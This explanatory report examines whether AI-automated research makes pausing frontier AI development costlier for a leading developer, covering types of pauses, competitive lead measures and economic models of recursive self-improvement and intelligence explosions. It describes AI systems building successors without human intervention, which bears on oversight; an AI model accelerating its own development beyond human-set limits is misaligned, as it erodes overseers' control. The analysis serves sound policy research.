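# How AI-automated research changes what a pause costs a leading AI developer

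## The argument that automation makes pausing costlier

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and they increasingly use those models to help build the next ones. In 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, also held back parts of this work for safety reasons. A company that holds back while its rivals continue loses ground to them. Some people in the field expect that loss to grow as AI takes over more of the research, so that a one-month pause next year would set the leading developer back further than one today.

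A pause here means a deliberate halt or delay of some part of frontier AI development, the work of building models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. A leading developer that pauses can lose sales and staff, but the argument about automation concerns its lead, meaning how far its AI capabilities are ahead of its rivals'.

### How developers build a frontier model

Work on a new model begins with pretraining, in which engineers run text and other data through a neural network for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. At each step it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions.

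Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks sit in environments, simulated settings with some way of scoring the result. This stage can make a model much more capable. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), improvements made after pretraining can increase a model's capabilities without changing its perplexity, the standard score for how well it predicted text in pretraining.

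Developers work out what to put into either stage by running experiments, which are small training runs that test a change in the data, the network's design or the training method before they use it in a full run. They have to divide their chips between these experiments and the full runs. A method that works makes the next model more capable for the same amount of computing, so research matters as well as hardware.

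*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, describes research work as divided between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and allocate computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor runs for crashes, look for bugs and build the environments and datasets. Once a new model works, both groups often start using it before the public can.

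### What a developer can pause

A developer can stop at several points in that sequence. It can put off pretraining, as Anthropic did when it moved its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January. It can halt reinforcement learning on a model it already has. It can withhold a finished model from the public or from its own staff, or let staff use the model for everything except building a better one. Anthropic chose this last option as a waiting period, a fixed ban covering the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

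These pauses differ greatly in how much research they stop. If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally, its research continues at full speed, and its capability lead may even grow while outsiders see nothing new. If it delays pretraining, it can still run experiments and reinforcement learning, though some staff may move to other work. Anthropic moved people into security and monitoring, and OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training in August (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A waiting period only keeps the company from using its newest model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

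So a month of "pausing" delays progress by a full month only if nearly everything stops at once, including experiments. None of the partial measures comes close to that. Häggström (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He wants a complete stop and compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near a precipice.

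### What it means for AI to do AI research

Toner and colleagues use the term "automation" broadly, for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, from a tool that completes lines of code to systems that drive the entire process. In mid-2025, one workshop participant said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. AI helped mostly with engineering, while people still largely chose what to investigate.

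AI research is not yet fully automated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, though they might be able to "in the near future". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was a 60% or greater chance that a system able to build its successor without human intervention would exist by the end of 2028.

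AI can speed up researchers' work more than it speeds up progress. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at only about 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff may overestimate how much the tools help, but part of the difference is probably real, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for chips and for the experiment to finish. The cost of a pause depends on the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI progress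 runs with AI help than without it.

### The four premises

The underlying idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in an essay of 1964, which appeared in print in 1965, that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Applied to a company deciding whether to pause, it becomes an argument with four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up grows as models become more capable.
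3. The leader has more of it than its rivals.
4. Rivals cannot quickly copy the result.

The conclusion is that each month of pausing costs the leader more than the last. A little arithmetic shows why it needs all four.

One way to measure what a leading developer loses by stopping everything for a month is to ask how long a rival, at its current pace, would need to make the progress the leader gave up. If the two would progress at the same pace without AI, and AI speeds up the leader's research by a factor of L and the rival's by a factor of R, the rival would need L ÷ R months. If the rival could copy the results faster than it could rediscover them, the loss is the copying time instead. The speed-ups below are hypothetical.

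| Case | Speed-ups now (L, R) | Speed-ups later (L, R) | Cost of a month now | Cost of a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 2, 1.5 | 4, 2 | 1.3 months | 2 months |
| AI gives no speed-up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 month | 1 month |
| The speed-up never grows | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.5 | 1.3 months | 1.3 months |
| The rival has just as much | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 1 month | 1 month |
| The rival copies a month's gains in two weeks | 2, 1.5 | 4, 2 | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |

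The cost rises only in the top row, and even there the third premise has to be stronger than it sounds. The leader's speed-up has to grow relative to the rival's, which a head start alone does not guarantee. If the leader's speed-up went from 2 to 4 while the rival's went from 1.5 to 3, the leader would have more help from automation throughout, but a one-month pause would still cost it 1.3 months.

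The size of the loss also depends partly on the unit. Measured in points of capability, the loss doubles even when the rival has just as much help from AI, because each month now brings twice the progress. But the rival also covers those points twice as fast, so the loss measured in months stays the same. Months are the relevant unit for judging how soon a rival will catch up, though points may matter to someone who fears a fixed threshold of dangerous capability.

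### Who holds the argument and who doubts it

The boldest version of this argument comes from the dominance doctrine, one of three camps that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies in a survey of expert statements. Its adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, including military power, over all others.

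The argument about pausing depends only on their first step. They expect that AI systems will at some point do most or all of the work of AI research, and that the supply of human experts will then stop limiting the pace. If chips or energy become the limit, AI will help by speeding up the design and production of better chips. From then on, each developer's pace will depend only on how good its best systems are at AI research. Any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", and it would grow faster and faster.

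Amadori and colleagues trace this belief to several sources. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner called it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Amodei has written that a temporary lead could turn into a durable advantage. In a pitch deck reported on by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Because pitch decks are meant to raise money, this is weak evidence that the prediction is true, but decent evidence that the idea circulates among the people who would have to decide on a pause.

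Amadori and colleagues describe the progress as "exponentially compounding", but their argument needs more than exponential growth. If two developers both improve by 10% a month, they stay the same number of months apart and the ratio between their capabilities doesn't change. For the ratio to grow, greater capability has to bring a higher rate of growth, and the follower has to be unable to use the leader's discoveries. These are the second and fourth premises, and they need evidence of their own.

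In an older view of technology, leads erode. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study its products and skip its dead ends, since the leader's success has shown which approach works. On this view, a large lead makes imitation more rewarding because there is more to copy. Amadori and colleagues' replacement doctrine is somewhat similar in that its adherents expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over the others.

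The evidence from 2026 is best on the first premise, but even there people close to the work disagree. METR concluded that most of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. According to Exame, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, with automation playing a smaller role. Both could be right, since they are describing different companies.

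Disagreement over the second premise is older and harder to settle. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures that workshop participants had in mind:

- AI multiplies research productivity by 1.2, then by 10 and eventually by 1,000, as each improvement helps to bring about the next.
- Automation spreads in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
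- AI speeds up some tasks enormously while the ones it cannot do hold back the whole. Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law.
- People keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and that AI cannot yet do, so they stay central even if progress is rapid.

The first picture is the only one in which the second premise holds throughout. The participants reached no consensus. Toner and colleagues doubt that early data will settle the matter, because both optimists and sceptics about automation can explain away a few surprising results.

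METR's assessment covers a single company, so it offers little evidence on the third premise. Amodei himself weakened the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that AI's contribution to building its successors was starting to show "across the industry". If every frontier developer has similar help, the leader's research speed-up gives it no advantage over the others. However, Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models that no rival could use, and Toner and colleagues expect companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer if research automation becomes important to their competitive position. AI Prospects' *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* supports both sides, arguing that the teams already working on a problem will be the first to solve it but that automation also makes hard problems easier for everyone.

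The fourth premise may be the least certain. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that redacts for this reason believes rivals could use its findings, so its protection depends on secrecy and lasts only as long as the findings stay secret. The redactions don't show how long that will be.

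### Why a rising cost would strain a promise to pause

Suppose a developer promises today to stop training once its models reach some level of danger. It gives up little by making the promise. But by the time its models reach that level, they will probably also be good at AI research, and if the argument is right, the developer would give up far more by stopping then than by stopping today. It would therefore have a new reason to break its promise. Rivals and governments can foresee this, so they have grounds to discount the promise from the start.

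Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, said that suspending training and evaluation of its most advanced models in September 2026 put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They were arguing for shared rules at the time, so they had some interest in stressing the disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he argues for slowing down and for legal speed limits on self-improvement. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international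 coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Coordination would help because a leading developer loses much less ground when its rivals pause too.

A rising cost would not by itself mean that a developer should pause early or never pause, because the benefit of pausing may rise too, possibly by more than the cost. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous models might behave, but that extra time with today's models would yield a great deal of insight.

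This report calculates whether automation increases how much of its lead a developer loses by pausing, and how steeply. It starts with how to measure the lead, since months and capability points can give different answers. It then models how AI progress feeds on itself, including the condition under which acceleration would sustain itself, estimates the present research speed-up, and checks what could stall the loop. Next, it uses a model of leader and follower, along with evidence on how fast rivals catch up, to estimate the lead lost in a month's pause, and compares that estimate with the real pauses of 2026. Finally, it considers whether a commitment to pause should bind before AI automates research, what should trigger it, and how far rules that bind rivals could reduce the loss.

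## Choosing a measure of the lead

Three possible measures of a developer's lead are time in months, the log gap (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's) and the capability share (the leader's share of the two developers' combined capability). The same event can shrink a lead by more than before on one measure and by less than before on another.

### Months

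The most direct measure is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A company deciding whether to pause would want to know this gap, but it has to be forecast because it depends on the follower's future chips, staff and help from AI. Most published figures instead give the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two gaps are equal only if the follower will take as long as the leader did to advance from that level to the leader's current one.

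Comparing the capabilities of different developers' models requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

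To compare the United States and China, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts back to the last day when the best US score was no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. In December 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3. The best US score was last at that level in April 2025, just before OpenAI released o3 with 146.8, so Qwen3-Max was about eight months behind.

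That figure is imprecise. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the range covers nearly a year of progress. An average over several years and many models is more reliable than a comparison of two models on one day.

Developers also release models only every few weeks or months, so the scores rise in steps. Suppose the leader's best model scores 150 until March, when a new one scores 158, and the follower reaches 151 in April. The leader passed 151 in March, so the backward-looking gap is one month. But the leader is seven points ahead, which is six months of progress at 14 points a year.

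Even an exact figure in months wouldn't show how much more the leader's models can do, because the pace of improvement changes. Epoch AI found that frontier models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A seven-month lead therefore amounted to less than 5 points at the old pace and almost 9 at the new one.

### The log gap

A ratio does show how much more capable the leader is, but it requires a scale with a true zero. The ECI's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so dividing 154 by 145 is meaningless. Effective compute is more suitable. It is the compute used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a developer that learns to reach the same level with half the compute has doubled its efficiency and gets twice the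 effective compute from the same chips.

If the leader's capability on such a scale is A_L and the follower's is A_F, the log gap is

D = ln(A_L ÷ A_F).

Equal capability gives D = 0, a twofold advantage gives 0.69, and a fourfold advantage gives 1.39. The logarithm is convenient because effective compute grows multiplicatively, and each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount to D.

The log gap has a simple relation to months when both developers follow the same path. Suppose the follower is m months behind and the logarithm of capability rises by g each month. The leader is already where the follower will be in m months, so

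D = g × m.

If capability doubles every three months, g is ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23, and a six-month lead means a fourfold advantage. If progress then becomes twice as fast for both developers, a six-month lead means a sixteenfold advantage.

The relation fails when the leader and the follower are on different paths, for instance because one has more chips or has started to copy the other. The follower may then be close to catching up even with far less capability. The log gap alone doesn't show how fast the follower is closing it.

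Differences in ECI points, unlike ratios of ECI scores, behave somewhat like a log gap because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, each step up in AI capability requires multiplying the amount of computing. If a lead grows from five ECI points to nine, the log gap has probably grown too.

### Capability share

The leader's capability share is

s = A_L ÷ (A_L + A_F).

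Dividing the top and bottom by A_L gives 1 ÷ (1 + A_F ÷ A_L). Since A_F ÷ A_L equals e^(−D),

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D)).

The leader's share is 50% when the two developers are level and approaches 100% as the leader pulls away. This measure may suit someone who worries about a contest between the two, such as one developer's systems attacking networks that the other's systems defend, because the outcome depends on how their capabilities compare. It ignores third parties and stays the same if both developers become ten times as capable.

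How much the share moves when the gap changes follows from differentiating s with respect to D:

ds/dD = e^(−D) ÷ (1 + e^(−D))².

This is the product of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D)), which is s, and e^(−D) ÷ (1 + e^(−D)), which is the follower's share, 1 − s. So

ds/dD = s(1 − s).

The product is largest at parity, where it is 0.25, and falls towards zero as the lead grows. The table shows this for developers whose capability doubles every three months.

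| Lead in months | Log gap D | Leader's share s | s(1 − s) | Share lost if the lead shrinks by one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 5.8 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.69 | 67% | 0.22 | 5.3 percentage points |
| 6 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.16 | 4.0 percentage points |
| 12 | 2.77 | 94% | 0.06 | 1.4 percentage points |

A claim about points of capability can therefore be true while the same claim about share is false. If a leader that is three months ahead loses one month of its lead, the log gap falls by 0.23 and the share by 5.3 percentage points. If automation doubles the pace of both developers and the lead has grown to six months, losing a month lowers the log gap by 0.46, twice as much as before, but lowers the share by only 3.1 percentage points.

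The result depends on the lead having grown. If the pace had doubled and the lead were still three months, losing a month would take away 8.4 percentage points, more than before. Anyone who says that a pause takes away a growing share has to assume that the leader isn't already too far ahead.

### Forgone progress and lost ground

The progress a leader gives up by pausing can differ from the ground a rival gains on it. Suppose the leader improves by two points a month, the rival improves by one, and the leader is six points ahead. If the leader stops completely for a month, it forgoes two points of progress, but its lead shrinks by only one point, from six to five. Without the pause, the lead would have grown to seven.

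Let g_L and g_F be the monthly growth of the leader's and the follower's log capability. If the leader stops completely for T months, it forgoes g_L × T of progress while the follower gains g_F × T. The two amounts are equal only if both developers progress at the same speed.

If AI speeds up only the leader, the leader forgoes more progress with each month of pausing, but the follower gains no more ground than it would have without the speed-up. A leader that hopes to build a decisive advantage therefore has a new reason to avoid a pause, because it would give up more growth in its lead, while a leader that mainly fears being overtaken does not. The hypothetical losses in the earlier table of speed-ups are forgone progress, converted into months at the rival's pace.

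The lead can be measured in forward-looking months, meaning the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. If the rival needs six months and the leader pauses for one, five months remain, however fast the leader was moving before the pause. Each month of pausing therefore shortens the lead by one month, as long as the rival keeps to its course. People who say that each month of pausing "costs more than a month" must be counting the progress the leader forgoes or expecting the rival to speed up.

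A leader that slows down without stopping may not lose any of its lead. If the leader in the example improved by one and a half points during the month instead of two, it would give up half a point of progress but still extend its lead from six points to six and a half.

The rival's pace may also depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories, which can learn from US models and methods, to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. If the laboratories have less to learn from during a pause, they will gain less ground than their earlier pace would suggest.

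### How large leads are now

Leads at the very top are short. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, but according to Epoch AI, the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks.

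Those seven weeks are how long it took anyone to beat the best public model, so they are close to a forward-looking gap measured in hindsight. The figure understates how long a company stays ahead, because a company sometimes beats its own model. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI's o3-pro followed its o3 on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models.

Amodei described similar gaps in his essay of 30 November 2026, writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He had a reason to present the gaps as narrow, because he was explaining why a six-week delay was a substantial concession. The turnover at the top of the ECI supports his claim about the US companies.

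The next group consists largely of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. It also puts the gap at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take almost seven months. Some of the disagreement may arise because models are released at intervals, but the four-month figure is best treated as approximate.

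Chinese models trailed US ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The Chinese lag is much longer than the open-weight lag, which is odd because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason must be that the Chinese average includes the long period when nobody could match GPT-4. Four to seven months seems a fair range for the public gap in 2026.

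Neither ECI points nor months measure capability share directly. A rough conversion can use IFP's estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, that 16 times as much computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. If both developers follow the same path, this implies a monthly growth rate g of ln 16 ÷ 13, or about 0.21.

| Lead | Months | Implied capability ratio | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of the ECI | 1.6 | 1.4 | 59% |
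| Open-weight lag, 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Average Chinese lag, 2023 to 2025 | 7 | 4.5 | 82% |
| The same with two months added for unreleased models | 9 | 6.8 | 87% |

On these figures, a month lost to the nearest US rival would change the leader's share about twice as much as a month lost to a Chinese developer nine months behind. The conversion is crude because the growth rate is uncertain and Chinese developers have not followed the same path with the same resources. But the order of the rows doesn't depend on the growth rate.

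The last row is there because public models understate a lead in unreleased ones. Epoch AI dates models by public release, which gives the right gap only if the leader and the follower hold their models equally long before release. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, and it adds two months to the US lead as a personal estimate. If the leader holds each model for four months and the follower for two, the lead in working models is two months longer than the lead in public ones.

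Outsiders rarely know these holding times, which matter most when comparing US companies, because the public gaps between them are only weeks long. A company that seems to be seven weeks behind could be ahead internally. A statement by Amodei shows how easily the two kinds of lead get confused. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos during those months, much of what the company gave up was its lead in released models, and its lead in capability may have shrunk far less.

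## Modelling how AI progress feeds on itself

A lead in capability widens by itself only if the developer with the better models also improves faster. Economists have long studied a similar feedback loop, in which a richer economy can pay for more research, which makes it richer still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies economists' methods to AI. In its model, better AI helps with research while research keeps getting harder, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

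### Research by people alone

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is algorithmic efficiency and N is the number of researchers, efficiency rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ × N^λ × A^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

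The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

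g = δ × N^λ × A^(−β).

With a fixed staff (N), the growth rate of efficiency (g) falls as efficiency (A) rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves g. To keep g steady, a developer has to keep hiring, so that the boost from new staff (λ times the growth rate of N) cancels the drag from harder ideas (β times g). The steady value of g is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of N.

AI has improved quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the pretraining performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But developers kept adding researchers and chips during that time. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort.

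### Adding AI to the workforce

The model can include AI by replacing N with research effort E, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power used for experiments. If the number of people and the supply of chips stop growing, research effort can rise only if the AI gets better.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The same training compute then produces a more capable model, and capability rises by b%. More capable AI does more useful research, so each 1% of capability adds a% to research effort. Effort rises by a × b%, and the rate of discovery by λ × a × b%. Meanwhile, the 1% gain has made the next one harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. Putting the two effects together,

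g ∝ A^(λab − β).

The growth rate rises with efficiency if λ × a × b is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition in the form that Cunningham and colleagues use:

(λ ÷ β) × a × b > 1.

The three terms are the return to research (λ ÷ β), how strongly research effort responds to capability (a), and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency (b). If their product exceeds 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as people and chips stop growing.

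Because the terms multiply, one low term can weaken the whole feedback loop. If the return to research is 1.2 and b is 1 but a is only 0.5, the product is 0.6. The choice of scale for capability doesn't affect the product, since a scale that doubles b also halves a.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a research note for METR that the term they know least about is a, which measures how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress. The paper's rough calibration puts the product below 1 but rising, and the two authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

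Feedback loops are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which run better tools for designing chips. But a loop strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or hardware would be unusual.

### The three regimes

The table shows results for a hypothetical developer whose algorithmic efficiency initially takes six months to double. β is 1 throughout, and only the product of the three terms varies.

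| Regime | Product | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzling out | 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17, 24 | 37 years |
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |

When progress fizzles out, it slows without stopping, and each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. Steady growth requires a product of exactly 1, so it is unlikely to last long. In the accelerating run, the doublings come so fast that efficiency would reach infinity before the end of the 21st month. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of infinite growth in a finite time.

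A product above 1 can also bring a less dramatic change. If the product is still 1.5 but β is 0.25, each doubling would take only 8% less time than the last, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

The same runs show what a complete halt would do. If the developer stops everything for a month and then resumes where it left off, it reaches every later level exactly one month late, whichever regime it is in. What differs is how much progress a month contains:

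| Regime | Loss of efficiency from a one-month halt, at month 6 | At month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzling out | 10% | 6% |
| Steady exponential growth | 11% | 11% |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 13% | 49% |

The bottom row differs from the others because it includes the second premise of the argument about pausing, that the speed-up grows with capability. But this premise doesn't imply that the developer should pause early. In this simple model, pausing in month 2 or in month 17 leaves the developer equally far behind its original course at month 18. The timing of a pause can matter only because of other factors, such as rivals or growth in the supply of chips.

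### How much software improves per doubling of research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson study the special case in which AI does all the research on AI. They ask whether progress could then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware, through better algorithms, training methods and data alone. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

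Whether AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research depends on a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research effort put into the software so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes AI four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much research, which the larger workforce finishes in less time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only about 40%, so the next doubling takes longer.

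In the Jones model's notation, r is λ ÷ β, the return to research. Eth and Davidson define the workforce so that a 1% rise in efficiency lets the chips run 1% more AI researchers. This makes a × b equal to 1, so those two terms drop out and the condition becomes r > 1.

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles every six months while research input doubles every nine, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

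Tadepalli compares their range with estimates from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | Several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
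| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The chess and computer vision evidence is also relevant only if research on language models gets harder at a similar rate. So these figures suggest that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but they don't show that it is likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% probability that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

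Tadepalli objects to measuring research by the number of AI workers because this assumes that quantity can always replace quality. If it could, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

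If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and its AI workforce doesn't grow. A software intelligence explosion requires the returns on efficiency and capability to each exceed 1. Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

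### Full automation and one-off speed-ups

In these models, full automation does not necessarily lead to the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, because ideas still get harder to find even when research no longer needs people.

Suppose a developer's efficiency doubles every six months until AI takes over all its research and multiplies research effort by ten overnight. If λ is 0.5, progress immediately becomes about three times as fast. But if r is 0.8, each further doubling of efficiency enlarges the AI workforce too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and growth begins to slow.

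Progress would slow so gradually that it would remain faster than before automation for almost four years. In that time, efficiency would rise 10,000-fold, compared with about 240-fold at the old pace. Outside observers would see an enormous acceleration, even though the feedback loop was always too weak to sustain one.

In this case, a developer that paused for a month just after automation would forgo three times as much progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, as one that paused for a month just before it. Progress would then slow slightly each month, so later pauses of the same length would forgo slightly less.

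AI can also speed up research for a long time before research is fully automated. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) simulated a feedback loop that always stays too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The loop still shortened the time to human-level AI from 24 years to 21, and to far more capable AI from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, so these times are not forecasts.

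An explosion does not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but that share can shrink fast enough for progress to accelerate indefinitely.

The three terms may also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could cause growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half of the cost of training. If AI makes one of them almost free, overall efficiency doubles, but it can't improve further until someone improves the other process. The product could exceed 1 during the spurt and fall below it afterwards.

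An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, while improving slowly at work that is harder to grade. A leader could then pull far ahead in the skills that speed up its own research but gain a much smaller lead in others. Whether this would matter to a rival depends on what the two are competing over.

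### Loops that run through the economy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips, but better AI also earns money, and developers spend much of it on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy with two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, AI speeds up research in several fields, and progress in one field, such as chip design, helps the others. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in computing power and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would do so alone.

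In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI in their model would need to take over only 13% of tasks to bring on explosive growth, if it took over the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would be enough to double steady growth. Chip research matters especially because its returns have diminished more slowly than those in other fields. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

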